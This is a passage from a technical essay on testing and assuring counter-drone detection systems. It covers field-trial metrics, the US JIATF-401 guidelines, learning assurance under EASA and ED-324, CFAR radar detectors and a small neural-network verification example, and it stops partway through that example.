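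Suppose a drone spends 20 minutes of a one-hour test in the monitored area, at distances between 0.5 and 5 km. The system starts an identified track after 2 minutes, holds it for 9 minutes, loses the drone for 3, and follows it for the last 6 as a new track. It first detects the drone at 3.2 km, its longest detection range in the test. During the 40 minutes without a drone, it reports a bird as a drone for 5 minutes. In minutes, TP is 15, FN is 5, FP is 5 and TN is 35.

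| Metric | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of detection | TP / (TP + FN) | 75% |
| Missed alarm rate | FN / (TP + FN) | 25% |
| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | 75% |
| F1 score | 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) | 0.75 |
| False alarm rate | FP / (FP + TN) | 12.5% |
| Far range ratio | (farthest detection − nearest drone position) / (farthest − nearest drone position) | 2.7 / 4.5 = 0.6 |
| Track completeness | Time with at least one track / time in area | 75% |
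| Longest track segment | Longest single track / time in area | 45% |
| Track continuity | Number of separate tracks on the drone | 2 |
| Tracking immediateness | Time from entry to first track | 2 minutes |

Other metrics measure how far the reported position and speed are from the true ones, and how often the system shows several tracks for one drone.

A system with a 75% probability of detection might follow every drone for three quarters of its flight, or it might follow three of every four drones for the whole flight and miss the fourth entirely. The second case is far more dangerous for a base. Testers can use track completeness to distinguish the two, but only if they report it for each drone instead of averaging it over all flights.

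A more serious problem is that the false alarm rate's definition and formula don't match. The definition is the share of alarms that are false, which is 25% in the example, but the formula gives the share of drone-free time with a false alarm, which is 12.5%.

Moving the system to another site can also change one figure but not the other. Suppose drones are present for only 20 minutes a day at the new site, and the system performs as it did in the trial. It would correctly report a drone for 15 minutes a day and wrongly report one for about 178. The formula would still give 12.5%, but 92% of the alarm time would be false. Neither figure gives the number of false alarms per day, which the airbase requirement limits, so a buyer has to ask for it separately.

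The combined score also depends heavily on the weights. Suppose system A scores 0.9 for detection, 0.8 for tracking and 0.4 for identification, and system B scores 0.7, 0.7 and 0.8. With equal weights, B scores higher, 0.73 to 0.70. If detection counts for half and the other two for a quarter each, A scores higher, 0.75 to 0.73. Both weightings are legitimate, since a base that has good cameras for identification may care mostly about detection. But a buyer who reads only another agency's combined score could pick the wrong system.

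### The trials in Greece, Belgium and Spain

The researchers first tried the method in simulation. Because manufacturers' models were proprietary, they built a basic model of a generic system, leaving out weather and radio emissions. The simulation let them check how the metrics responded to changes in the system's performance, but not how a real sensor would perform.

Field trials followed at three sites. The trial in Greece came first and used the political rally scenario. Those at the Lombardsijde military base in Belgium and the ATLAS test centre in Spain used other scenarios, including the land and maritime borders. Teams flew commercial and home-built drones on scripted routes at various heights and speeds. Police units also flew blind missions without a set route, to imitate more erratic flying. The researchers then scored each system against the logged positions and compared the results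 with data from the participating companies.

*Standardized Evaluation of Counter-Drone Systems* concludes that the trials confirmed that the method can tell systems apart. It publishes no scores, because the performance data of tools that protect critical infrastructure are security-sensitive. That is a good reason, but it leaves outsiders relying on the developers' claim that the method works. A difference between two radars' scores, such as 0.8 and 0.7, matters only if it is larger than the variation between repeated flights against the same radar. The researchers could probably have published that variation for an unnamed system at little risk.

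### The US guidelines and Project Flytrap 5.0

The US nuclear security agency, for which Sandia National Laboratories works, had earlier supported research on a common test method, which appeared in 2017. The method covered test techniques, performance measures, drone types, critical variables and data analysis, but it never became a standard.

*CUAS STATISTICAL PERFORMANCE METRICS AND CHARACTERIZATION*, a later set of slides from Sandia (Brooks, 2020), plots separately the distances at which a system sensed, assessed and neutralised a drone. It lists altitude, speed and type of drone as other important variables. A single "detection range" would hide the gap between sensing and assessment. If a system sensed a drone at 4 km but could confirm what it was only at 2 km, a drone flying towards it at 15 metres per second would take more than two minutes to cover the distance between those points.

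The current US effort comes from Joint Interagency Task Force 401, which the Department of War (formerly the Department of Defense) set up in August 2025. Its director, Brigadier General Matt Ross, told CTC Sentinel (2026) that the department wanted to coordinate work already under way in "pockets of excellence" and share the lessons with other agencies. In March 2026 the task force adopted guidelines that require testers to record the same core performance data in every test of a system against small drones, according to ExecutiveGov's *JIATF-401 Adopts Standard Testing Guidelines for Counter-Drone Tech*. It should then be possible to combine results from different services.

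At first the public saw only a summary of the guidelines. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon counter-drone task force issues guidance on testing, federal surveillance laws* reported that the aim was repeatable tests whose data would not end up in "disparate silos of unknown provenance and inconsistent quality". The task force later released the full unclassified text. The official notice, the Department of War's *JIATF 401 Publishes Testing and Evaluation Criteria to Inform Future Demonstrations*, describes a framework for testing and data generation but doesn't list the core data or the metrics, so it is unclear from the notice whether the guidelines count false alarms per day or avoid the ambiguities in the European metrics.

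The guidelines are also meant to speed up purchases by removing redundant tests. C-UAS Hub reports that Ross calls quick delivery of advanced systems to troops the task force's "one measure of effectiveness". Shared data can save months if the first test was sound. But a second test by a different team is one of the few ways to discover that the first was flawed, so buyers should be careful about which repeat tests they treat as redundant.

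Project Flytrap 5.0, an exercise in Lithuania in May 2026, was the first to apply the guidelines. The US Army's V Corps led it, with British and Australian forces and companies taking part. Lieutenant Colonel Adam Scher of the task force writes in *Joint interagency task force enables standardized counter-UAS assessment* (2026) that the exercise assessed more than 20 systems. An Army development command collected instrumented data while soldiers used the equipment and gave feedback. All the services and the agencies that have joined the task force can use the data.

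Scher gives no results for any system. His account shows that testers were able to apply the guidelines in a large exercise, but no public evidence shows whether the systems that scored best there also work best in service. Agencies with access to the data could check this by comparing trial scores with later records of missed drones and false alarms.

The US and the UK have also agreed, in a declaration of intent, to set common data standards for counter-drone systems (Scher, 2026, *US, UK set joint counter-drone technology standards*). The task force will require compliance from systems entering its marketplace, through which US agencies and allied countries can buy equipment. A shared format makes it easier to combine sensors and would spare testers from converting each supplier's files. Compliance doesn't show that a system works well, because a poor classifier can also produce correctly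 formatted output.

### Limits of field trials and the replies to them

CWA 18150 was written for civil security users. Nine of its ten scenarios have a single intruding drone, and none has a drone flying faster than 30 km/h (about 8 metres per second), roughly half the speed of the quadcopter in the earlier examples. CEN replies that military scenarios are "certainly also highly relevant" and that users can add their own to the document's open structure. This is convincing for the procedure, since loggers, synchronised clocks and most of the metrics work equally well at an airbase. CEN also recommends testing with at least 20 targets at once, which is closer to a military attack. An armed force would still have to write its own scenarios and thresholds, and two forces that did so separately would lose much of the comparability that a standard offers.

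Another difficulty is that the need for control conflicts with the need for realism. Testers need to repeat a flight while changing one condition at a time to find out why a system fails, but they also need birds, traffic, bad weather and pilots who don't follow a script to find out how it will perform in service. CEN accepts that it is very difficult to repeat a field test under the same conditions. COURAGEOUS combines scripted flights, which allow comparison, with free flights, which add realism, and logs the conditions throughout.

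This works best for passive sensors, which can all observe the same flight. Radars can interfere with one another, so CEN recommends testing them in sequence. If one radar is tested on a quiet morning and the next at dusk with a flock of birds nearby, the second may raise more false alarms even if it is the better radar. Testers could see the difference in conditions from the logs, but not how much of the gap in scores it caused. They could alternate the radars over several days so that each is tested in a similar mix of conditions, but this costs more and still requires enough flights.

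Another weakness of black-box tests is that they don't show how a system reaches its outputs, which matters most for learned models. CEN does test AI functions by checking whether the system can tell birds from drones, recognise a home-built drone, and keep the same track when a drone passes behind a building. Separate metrics for tracking and identification also help to locate faults. If a system tracks a drone throughout its flight but identifies it for only half the time, the classifier is probably the weak part.

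None of this shows what the classifier relied on. One classifier may have learned the pattern of spinning rotors, and another may have learned peculiarities of the few drone types in its training data. Both could get the same score if the testers flew those drone types. CEN recommends using the same drones in all tests so that results are comparable, but suppliers who know the list can train on those drones. Scores could then rise without any improvement against other drones.

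Proponents can reply that a buyer doesn't need to know how a system works if it keeps working, and that a trial is often the only option when the supplier won't reveal the design. Testers can also add drones that they keep secret from suppliers and replace regularly. This would make a high score much more convincing, but results would be harder to compare from one year to the next. Testers still couldn't tell why a system failed, or whether its model had already been trained on a supposedly new drone. For that, the buyer needs access to the supplier's training data and development records.

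## The case for assuring the development process

A field trial shows how a counter-drone system performed on the days of the test. Civil aviation regulators judge how a system will perform on other days largely by how its developers built it. Their strongest argument for this approach is that no trial can cover every condition. Suppose testers want to fly four types of drone in three kinds of light, four bands of wind, three levels of rain and all four seasons. That makes 576 combinations, and one 20-minute flight in each would take 192 hours. A single flight would reveal little about how the system performs in that combination, and each new type of drone would add 144 more combinations.

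Development records can also reveal faults that a good test score hides. For example, a reviewer with a list of the recordings in the *DroneShield-AI* sound dataset and their origins could find the mismatched collections without any flights. On this view, a buyer should trust a component only if the developer can trace each requirement to the data that represent it, the training run that used those data and the model that went into service.

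### Learning assurance

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), the EU's civil aviation safety regulator, calls its version of this approach learning assurance. It covers all the planned work done to show, with adequate confidence, that developers have found and corrected the errors in a learning process. The resulting component has to meet its requirements, generalise to new inputs and be robust.

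In conventional assurance, engineers trace each line of hand-written code to the requirement it serves and check that their tests run every line. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer) explains why neither check works for a neural network. Nobody can trace a network's weights, the numbers it learns in training, to individual requirements. Every input exercises all the neurons to some degree, so a single test can reach 100% coverage.

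Aviation engineers usually draw development as a V. They work down one side from the system's requirements to the detailed design, then up the other side, testing each level against its requirements. According to EASA, a 2020 project adapted the V into a W for machine learning. In the first half of the W, developers write requirements for the ML component, collect and check data, train the model and test it on held-out data. In the second half, they convert the trained model into software for the hardware used in service, check that it still performs as well, and test it inside the whole system.

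*Overview of Initiatives Suitable for Learning Assurance of AI-Based Military Products* (2025), by de Cacqueray, Ribas de Amaral and Capdevila Llompart of Airbus Defence and Space, applies this tracing process to a hypothetical camera system that helps a tanker aircraft refuel others in flight. One system requirement is that the detector shall work in clear and cloudy skies. For the ML component, this becomes four lighting conditions: sunny morning, cloudy morning, sunny afternoon and cloudy afternoon. Each condition must make up 25% of the images in the main datasets, and each image must have a label for its lighting. If the detector later fails on cloudy afternoons, engineers can work back through the data and requirements to look for the cause.

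The example also shows that a step in a traceable chain can be unsound. The lighting label is based on the image's average brightness, which can distinguish sunny from cloudy conditions but can hardly distinguish a sunny morning from a sunny afternoon. The records could show exactly 25% for each condition even if many of the labels were wrong. A reviewer therefore has to check that each step is present and makes sense.

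Bezzecchi and colleagues summarise several other demands in EASA's guidance. Developers have to define quality requirements for their data and verify the data against them. They must test performance on independent datasets that reflect operating conditions, and show that converting the model for its final hardware doesn't degrade it. They also have to give quantifiable bounds on how well the model generalises, which is much harder. EASA will at first accept only models that learn offline from labelled examples and don't change in use.

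### ED-324/ARP6983 and its status

Since 2019, a joint committee of two aviation standards bodies, the European EUROCAE and the American SAE International, has been developing a standard for this process (ED-324 at EUROCAE, ARP6983 at SAE). It covers aircraft equipment and ground equipment for air traffic management. Once regulators accept it, developers could use it to show that they comply with the rules.

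The publication date of ED-324 has slipped several times. In *Certified ML Object Detection for Surveillance Missions*, Belcaid, Bonnafous and colleagues (2024) expected a first public version in the second quarter of 2025. The committee's slides for a US technical meeting, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (SAE International and EUROCAE, 2025), gave June 2026 and mentioned about 1,800 comments from SAE's first ballot. EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) gave the third quarter of 2026. In late October 2026, the committee's web page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, still listed the document as a draft with a target of 31 December 2026, and no notice of publication seems to have followed. A supplier who claims in December 2026 to comply with ED-324 can therefore only mean a draft, and the buyer should ask which one.

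EASA's rules are also incomplete. Its first proposal on AI assurance, which was open for consultation until March 2026, refers to the draft standard. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported in September that the agency was moving towards requirements for particular areas of aviation. None of this will bind a military buyer, because EU law leaves military and state aircraft outside EASA's remit, so an armed force that wants ED-324 will have to write it into the contract.

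The first issue of the standard is deliberately narrow. It covers only models that learn offline from labelled examples, and it leaves out information security and human factors. Aviation engineers assign each item an assurance level from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to E, where it would have no effect on safety, and the first issue excludes levels A and B.

### The six stages of AMLAS

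AMLAS, a method from the University of York, organises similar work around a written argument. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues published it in 2021 as *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems*, and the aviation committee considered it when drafting ED-324. It has six stages, which a developer of the airbase's radar classifier could follow like this:

1. Scoping. Engineers describe the system, its surroundings and the component's role, and decide which of the system's safety requirements the component has to meet. One might limit how often it labels a crewed aircraft as a drone.
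2. Safety requirements. They turn these into performance and robustness requirements that testers can measure on the model, and check with experts that nothing important got lost.
3. Data management. They specify what the data must contain, then collect separate sets for training, for the developers' own tests and for verification. They record where the data came from and justify any gaps.
4. Model learning. They train candidate models, log their choices and select one using the developers' test data.
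5. Model verification. Testers check the selected model against its requirements using data that the developers haven't used, and where possible by mathematical analysis.
6. Deployment. Engineers install the model in the system, test it there and plan how the system will handle its errors.

Each stage contributes evidence and reasoning to an assurance case, a structured argument that a system is acceptable for a stated use. The case has a top-level claim, such as "the classifier is safe enough for use at this airbase", supported by narrower claims about the requirements, the data, the model and the installation, each with its own evidence. For example, the evidence that the training data cover the operating conditions might be a count of recordings by drone type, weather and season. If the count shows no recordings from the bird migration, a reader can see which claim fails and what depends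 on it. The buyer can then ask for recordings from the migration season or exclude that season from the approved conditions.

The people who write an assurance case usually want the system approved, so they tend to look for evidence that supports their claims. The case works much better if an independent reviewer has the time, access and authority to look for evidence against those claims.

### What the UK and the European Defence Agency add

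JSP 936, the UK Ministry of Defence's 2024 directive on dependable AI, requires defence organisations to appoint a senior officer for responsible AI and project teams to assess risks, including ethical ones, from early in a system's life. It works alongside existing rules on safety, security and law. British defence already uses safety cases for much of its equipment, so the argument from AMLAS could become part of a larger safety case. As a general directive, JSP 936 doesn't set a false-alarm limit for a radar classifier, so the team buying the classifier still has to write testable requirements.

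The European Defence Agency's advice to buyers on specifying properties and assessing risks is part of a ten-step process that connects the technical work to the stages of a military purchase. The buyer takes an active part throughout. This matters because a developer who documents every training run may still not know how many false alarms a particular unit can handle.

### A drone detector built to the draft standard

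Belcaid and colleagues, from the French company CS Group and two research institutes, followed part of the draft standard while developing a real system to detect drones over sensitive sites. A radar scans out to 5 km across 120 degrees and sorts objects into drones, birds and others. It sorts small objects poorly, so a camera confirms what they are. The paper deals only with the camera, which must detect any object of at least half a metre at up to 800 metres. A drone flying at 15 metres per second covers that distance in less than a minute.

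The team began with scenarios from experts. In one, a drone half a metre wide approaches from the left at 1 metre per second on a clear winter afternoon, starting 450 metres away, with low buildings behind it and the sun in view. The team derived the system's operating conditions from such scenarios, and then conditions that a computer can check on an image.

| Subject | Condition for the system | Related condition for the image |
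|---|---|---|
| Drone | Two or four rotors, 0.5 to 1 metre | Object size of 20 to 400 "px²", with 95% between 20 and 100 |
| Position | Entry from any part of the surveillance area | Even spread across the width and height of the image |
| Background | Urban, suburban or countryside | Main visual patterns with a wavelength above 20 pixels |
| Light | 6 am to 10 pm, sunny to slightly cloudy | Average brightness within a set range |

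This second step is the most useful part of the method because it replaces "the complete range of conditions", which nobody can search a dataset for, with something countable, such as the number of images with a drone near the left edge. When the team checked, 70% of the objects were in a narrow area at the centre. A network trained on these images could miss drones near the edges, where they first enter the camera's view. A trial might not reveal this problem if the radar always pointed the camera accurately, because the failures would appear only when the radar was slightly off.

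The team corrected the imbalance by augmentation, which means making new training images from existing ones. Their software surrounds a 1920 by 1080 pixel photograph with more background images, then saves a random 640 by 640 pixel window containing the drone as a new image. The drone keeps its size but can be anywhere in the frame. The team also placed objects on other backgrounds, varied the brightness, and joined four small images into mosaics. The new dataset has more than three times as many images as the original, with zero to four drones per image and their positions spread evenly.

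The requirements divide the surveillance area into three zones. The model must classify objects with at least 90% accuracy in the two nearer zones and 80% in the farthest, and take at most 50 milliseconds. The team compared two types of detector with similar accuracy and chose a small version of YOLOv3, which examines an image in one pass, because the two-stage alternative was too slow. To keep small drones visible, the software cuts the image into overlapping tiles instead of shrinking the whole image. It uses eight full-resolution tiles for the farthest zone and three larger ones for the nearer zones.

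Deployment took several attempts. The model was too slow on the CPU of the chosen computer, an Nvidia Xavier AGX, even after the team rewrote the model's arithmetic. It ran much faster on the GPU. The first column of figures below gives the reported time per tile. The other two multiply that time by the number of tiles, because the team found that batching the eight tiles saved no time.

| Version on the graphics processor | One tile | Three tiles (nearer zones) | Eight tiles (farthest zone) |
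|---|---|---|---|
| Original network, 32-bit numbers | 26 ms | 78 ms | 208 ms |
| Simplified network, 32-bit numbers | 20 ms | 60 ms | 160 ms |
| Simplified network, 16-bit numbers | 15 ms | 45 ms | 120 ms |

These versions used an Nvidia library that the team couldn't inspect, so the team wrote its own code for the library's main operation. They accepted a lower speed to get code they could trace, though only as far as Nvidia's drivers and hardware.

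### What the project leaves open

Belcaid and colleagues report that the model meets the 50-millisecond limit. According to the table, every version meets it for a single tile, but only the fastest version meets it for a whole image, and only in the nearer zones. The delay itself hardly matters, because a drone at 15 metres per second flies less than two metres in 120 milliseconds. But the ambiguity over whether the limit applies to a tile or a whole image could lead to a dispute over acceptance.

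The requirement for a "false alarm rate of less than 20%" has the same problem and larger consequences, because it has no stated unit. Take a quiet site with two drones a day, where the radar sends the camera 100 false alarms a day:

- If 20% is the share of all alarms that are false, and the camera confirms both drones, the operator sees one false alarm every two days.
- If 20% is the share of the radar's false alarms that the camera wrongly confirms, the operator sees 20 a day.
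- If 20% is the share of drone-free images with a false detection, a camera that takes one image a second produces 720 an hour.

Two other requirements contain errors. The model must have a "non missed UAV rate" below 20%, which literally means it must detect fewer than one drone in five. The limit must be meant for the rate of missed drones. The limits on object size are in square pixels, but the team checks them by noting that almost 95% of the boxes are smaller than 100 by 100 pixels, which is 10,000 square pixels and far above the upper limit of 400. Both the limits and the check probably refer to side lengths. These may be only slips in a short conference paper, but the whole method depends on precise links between requirements and data, and a wrong unit can make a dataset appear compliant when it isn't.

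The operating conditions also limit what a military buyer can learn from the project. They exclude fixed-wing drones, rain and fog. They cover hours up to 10 pm but only sunny and slightly cloudy light, so it is unclear whether they include winter evenings. Distant aeroplanes and helicopters, which the camera could confuse with drones, are treated as rare exceptions. The project team suggests keeping them rare by not installing the system near airports, which an airbase could not do. The study does not cover the radar classifier, which has to reject thousands of tracks an hour.

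A rule about position can confirm that drones appear evenly across the frame in the augmented images, but not that those images resemble what the camera will see. The new positions are probably the least doubtful change. When a drone is at the exact centre of the photograph, roughly seven in ten of the possible windows lie entirely inside the photograph and contain only real pixels. The camera image is also cut into tiles, and a drone can appear anywhere in a tile, so an even spread is a sensible target even if the radar aims well. Objects placed on new backgrounds are more doubtful because the network could learn to recognise traces of editing, and mosaics contain borders that no real scene has.

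The order of the steps adds to the doubt, because the team augmented the data before dividing them into training, validation and test sets. Unless they kept all the images made from one photograph in the same set, the model could be tested on the same drone and sky it was trained on, and its score would be too high. The Airbus example requires that each image belong to only one dataset, but two crops of the same photograph count as different images, so putting them in different sets would satisfy that rule. It would be safer to divide the original photographs by flight first, augment only the training set, and test on unaltered images. Testers could obtain real images with off-centre drones by pointing the camera slightly away from them.

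The paper reports no measured accuracy, miss rate or false-alarm rate. The 90% and 80% figures are targets, and nobody outside the project can tell whether the model reached them. The paper provides good evidence that the process can find a flaw in the data before anyone flies a drone, but it doesn't show that correcting the flaw improved the detector. Testing the same network with and without the correction, on real images with drones near the edges, would have shown whether it did.

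### Secrecy, opponents and assurance levels in military use

The Airbus study used two hypothetical cases to test whether the civil process suits military products: the refuelling camera and a system that recognises military targets in infrared images from a drone. De Cacqueray and colleagues concluded that the process could be applied to both, but identified three difficulties.

The first problem is secrecy, which may prevent a military customer from telling the developer where and how it will use the system. The developer then specifies incomplete or wrong operating conditions, collects data to match them, and verifies the model against the wrong requirements. The component can be unfit for its real task even if every document is in order. Secrecy also keeps real recordings from the developer, who then relies more on synthetic images, whose realism is in doubt.

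Opponents also adapt, so the developer can't list everything the model will encounter. The study's target-recognition case therefore requires decoys in 10% of the images in most datasets and in 40% of those for the robustness test. This requirement is easy to check, but it covers only the kinds of decoy the developer has thought of. The third difficulty is the pace of change, which may require more frequent updates than the civil process is designed for, and so a quicker way to reassess them.

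The authors suggest involving the customer in training the model, which would help most with the first difficulty. For a counter-drone classifier, the armed force could keep sensitive recordings on its own premises and let cleared engineers train and test the model there. The study did not build or test either system, so its favourable conclusion concerns only whether engineers can write the required documents. The authors thank the committee behind ED-324, which an Airbus employee co-chairs, and are hardly neutral about ED-324's usefulness, which makes their account of the difficulties more persuasive.

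The study also reveals a problem with assurance levels that it discusses only briefly. It assigns the target-recognition system level E, meaning no effect on safety, and stresses that a human operator makes the decisions, but it still recommends the full process for the sake of the mission. The scale suits a counter-drone classifier just as badly. If engineers assume that the operator will catch every wrong label, they can choose level E and avoid nearly all the assurance work. But the level could rise to A, where the first issue of ED-324 would not apply, if they assume that a wrong label could lead someone to shoot down a crewed aircraft. An armed force that adopts the standard should therefore set the amount of assurance work itself, taking into account missed attacks and friendly fire.

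### How much can process evidence prove?

Critics object that this evidence is indirect. A buyer can't learn from a well-kept log of training runs how many drones the component will miss. Careful development doesn't guarantee a good classifier, because the task may be too hard for the sensor, and it isn't always necessary for one. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) is similarly concerned that the draft of ED-324 emphasises development over evaluation of the finished model. The FAA wants applicants to set requirements for measurable characteristics of the deployed system, such as its expected error and its sensitivity to small changes in the input, and to show that the system meets them.

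Supporters of the process can reply that it includes such tests. Both the W-shaped process and AMLAS require developers to measure the trained model on separate data and check it again after installation. The committee's slides describe safety in machine learning as "synonymous with performance at thresholds". Supporters can also argue that aviation has long relied on process evidence for conventional software because testing alone can't show that a dangerous failure is extremely rare.

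That second reply is weaker for machine learning. Regulators trust the process for conventional software partly because they have decades of experience with aircraft that carry it. Learning assurance has no such record yet, and Bezzecchi and colleagues expected the first formal approvals only by the end of 2025. The guidance also leaves a lot to the developer. *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) derived more detailed operating conditions for a collision-avoidance system than earlier work had for the same use. Two teams could therefore both follow the guidance and still check their data against lists of operating conditions that differ greatly in quality.

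The objection is therefore right about acceptance, because process records can't replace a measured detection probability or false-alarm rate. A buyer who has only the records should not field the component. The records are more useful for judging how far to trust a trial result, because they can show whether the classifier was trained on the drones that testers flew. If they show a gap in the data, testers can use it to choose their next flights.

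The records can be difficult to get. A company that sells a finished product may refuse access to its training data, or may never have kept the logs, which nobody can reliably reconstruct afterwards. A buyer has the most leverage before signing the contract and should ask for access then. Even complete records would not be enough to meet EASA's demand for quantifiable bounds on how well a model generalises, which also requires a mathematical argument.

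## The case for mathematical guarantees

Radar engineers would recognize EASA's demand for quantifiable bounds, because they have long designed detectors to a stated false-alarm probability. They choose a probability, such as one in a million per resolution cell, and use a formula to find the threshold that achieves it at any given noise level. In *Learning to Detect with Constant False Alarm Rate*, Diskin, Okun and Wiesel (2022) argue that learned detectors are usually accurate and fast but lack the constant false-alarm rate that many applications require. On this view, a learned component should meet the same standard as the classical detector it replaces.

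A guarantee is attractive because it covers inputs that nobody has tested. If testers add 1,000 random disturbances to a radar recording and the system's label never changes, the next disturbance might still change it. A proof rules out a change for every disturbance within a stated limit. If a system with a valid proof performs worse than guaranteed, one of the proof's assumptions must be false, so engineers can look for the problem there. Whether a proof helps a counter-drone unit depends on how well its assumptions fit real echoes and whether it guarantees something the unit needs.

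### How the classical threshold works

The noise in a radar receiver changes over time, so a fixed threshold would produce too many false alarms on one day and miss drones on another. Cell-averaging constant false-alarm rate (CFAR) detection avoids this by setting the threshold to the average power in N reference cells near the cell under test, multiplied by a factor a. The radar reports an echo if the power in the cell under test exceeds this threshold. The average leaves out the guard cells next to the cell under test, so that a target's echo doesn't raise its own threshold. *Direction of Arrival Estimation with Virtual Antenna Array* (2025), for example, uses 56 reference cells and 25 guard cells.

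The factor a can be derived in four steps:

1. When a cell contains only noise, its power follows an exponential distribution with some mean μ. The chance that it exceeds a level t is exp(−t/μ).
2. The threshold is a · m, where m is the average of the reference cells. For a given m, the chance of a false alarm is exp(−a · m/μ).
3. The average m also varies randomly. If the reference cells are independent, each one contributes a factor of 1/(1 + a/N) to the expected value of that expression, so the false-alarm probability is P = (1 + a/N)^(−N).
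4. Solving for a gives a = N(P^(−1/N) − 1).

The noise level μ cancels out, so the same factor gives the same false-alarm probability at any noise level. For N = 16 and P = 10⁻⁶, the factor is 16 × (10^0.375 − 1), or about 21.9. If engineers knew the noise level exactly, a factor of 13.8 would be enough. Estimating the noise from only 16 cells therefore raises the threshold by about 2 decibels, so an echo must be stronger for the radar to report it. With 56 cells the factor falls to 15.7, but the reference cells then cover a larger area, which is less likely to be uniform.

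### When clutter breaks the assumptions

The formula holds if the noise power is exponentially distributed, the cells are independent, the average noise is the same in every cell, and the reference cells contain no other objects. Thermal noise in the receiver comes close to meeting these conditions, but ground clutter often doesn't.

Suppose a radar covers the edge of a wood, and the trees return ten times as much power as the open ground. For a cell just inside the wood, half of the 16 reference cells lie in the open and pull the average down. The false-alarm probability becomes (1 + a/N)^(−8) × (1 + a/(10N))^(−8), or about 1 in 2,800 instead of one in a million. Even if a cell's clutter is only twice as strong as the clutter in each of its reference cells, the probability is about 1 in 4,300.

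Strong echoes in the reference cells cause the opposite error. Suppose a drone's average echo is 100 times as strong as the noise and fluctuates randomly between looks, as a common radar model assumes. The detector reports the drone in about 81% of looks, but in only 34% if a vehicle with an equally strong echo is in one of the reference cells. A detection probability measured in flights over an empty field is therefore a poor estimate of the probability at a base with traffic.

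Engineers have designed many variants for such cases. *CT-CFAR A Robust CFAR Detector Based on CLEAN and Truncated Statistics* (2025) deals with reference cells contaminated by sidelobes, the weaker traces that a strong echo leaves elsewhere in the radar's output. Other engineers adjust the factor by experiment. Leaked clutter caused false alarms in an indoor radar that detects people who have fallen, so *Reliable Quasi-Static Post-Fall Floor-Occupancy Detection Using Low-Cost Millimetre-Wave Radar* (2026) tuned the factor on recordings of one person and an empty room. This is sensible, but the resulting false-alarm rate was measured in one room and no longer follows from a formula.

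The guarantee is also limited to noise in one cell during one look. It does not cover a whole radar map or echoes from birds. When a bird's echo crosses the threshold, the detector has worked correctly, and the classifier then has to reject the bird. Classical radar theory therefore gives a precedent for guarantees on the detector, but no ready-made formula for how often a classifier will label a bird as a drone.

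### Learned detectors with a constant false-alarm rate

An ordinary neural network is trained to minimise its average error over the conditions in its training data. It could raise false alarms on 0.1% of quiet samples and 1.9% of noisy ones and still average 1%. A user who needs a false-alarm rate of at most 1% in every condition would have to raise the detection threshold until the rate on noisy samples fell to 1%, and would then miss more drones in all conditions.

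In *CFARnet*, Diskin, Beer and colleagues (2022) train a network to avoid this. They call a detector CFAR if, at any threshold, its false-alarm probability is the same for all values of the unknown noise parameters. During training, they simulate many target-free samples for each of several noise conditions and compare the distributions of the network's scores across conditions. The training loss penalizes any difference, with a weight λ that sets how much the penalty counts relative to classification errors.

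The team compared this network with classical detectors and with an otherwise identical network trained without the penalty. They measured how many targets each detector found when its false-alarm rate was capped at 1% in all noise conditions.

- In non-Gaussian noise of unknown strength, the full classical test was the most accurate but took 25 milliseconds for 10,000 samples. CFARnet came close to it in 0.8 milliseconds. The ordinary network was just as fast, but its false-alarm rate changed with the noise.
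- In noise with an unknown correlation between neighbouring samples, CFARnet was slightly less accurate than the ordinary network at any single noise setting. It still found the most targets under the 1% limit, because it did not need a higher threshold to cope with the worst setting.
- In noise with a completely unknown pattern of correlations, and only 20 target-free samples to estimate it from, CFARnet was again slightly less accurate at a fixed setting but usually the best under the limit.

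Diskin and colleagues also prove that, as the number of samples grows, the CFAR detector with the lowest average error becomes equivalent to the generalised likelihood ratio test. This standard classical method estimates the unknown quantities and then compares how well the data fit models with and without a target. The proof assumes independent samples, a weak signal and a technical condition that separates the uncertainty about the target from the uncertainty about the noise. It does not cover the trained network, which only approximates this ideal detector and whose nearly constant false-alarm rate is an experimental result from simulated data.

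The paper acknowledges that the method needs synthetic data with full control over the noise parameters, and that very low false-alarm rates remain difficult. Its 1% limit is 10,000 times a radar's one in a million. To show the radar's rate by measurement with 95% confidence, testers need about three million independent target-free samples without a single false alarm. A radar can collect these quickly for thermal noise. But for clutter, testers would need a new set for every type of ground, season and wind strength, and neighbouring samples are rarely independent.

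Research on learned detectors has continued in both directions. *Hermitian Positive Definite Neural Networks for Matrix-CFAR Geometric Signal Detection* (2026) is designed for clutter that varies from place to place. *Detecting radar targets swarms in range profiles* (2026) compares a network with a classical detector set to a false-alarm probability of one in 1,000. The network's training loss measures only how far its outputs are from the correct labels, so it does not keep the false-alarm rate constant when the noise changes. A buyer who reads "CFAR" in a data sheet for a learned detector should ask whether it refers to a proof, a training penalty or a comparison with a classical baseline.

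### Neural-network verification, worked by hand

The user of a verification tool specifies a set of inputs and a property, and the tool tries to prove that a finished network's outputs have that property for every input in the set (*When to Trust AI*, 2023). The property is usually local robustness. A classifier f is locally robust at an input x, within a limit ε, if f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ whose values each differ from the corresponding values in x by at most ε.

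A network with two inputs and two hidden neurons is small enough to verify by hand. ReLU(z) equals z if z is positive and 0 otherwise.

- h1 = ReLU(x1 − x2)
- h2 = ReLU(x1 + x2)
- score = 2h1 − h2 + 1

A positive score means "drone". At the input (1, 0.5) the score is 2 × 0.5 − 1.5 + 1 = 0.5, so the label is "drone". We want to know whether the score stays positive if each input can vary by up to 0.1, with x1 between 0.9 and 1.1 and x2 between 0.4 and 0.6.

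The quickest method tracks the range of each quantity separately. The difference x1 − x2 is between 0.3 and 0.7, and so is h1. The sum x1 + x2 is between 1.3 and 1.7, and so is h2. The score is therefore at least 2 × 0.3 − 1.7 + 1 = −0.1 and at most 2 × 0.7 − 1.3 + 1 = 1.1. Because the lower bound is negative, these interval bounds do not prove that the score stays positive.

The lower bound is too pessimistic because it combines the smallest h1 with the largest h2. The smallest h1 needs x1 = 0.9 and the largest h2 needs x1 = 1.1, which can't both be true. An exact analysis keeps track of this connection. Both sums are positive over the whole range, so the ReLUs change nothing and the score simplifies to

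2(x1 − x2) − (x1 + x2) + 1 = x1 − 3x2 + 1.

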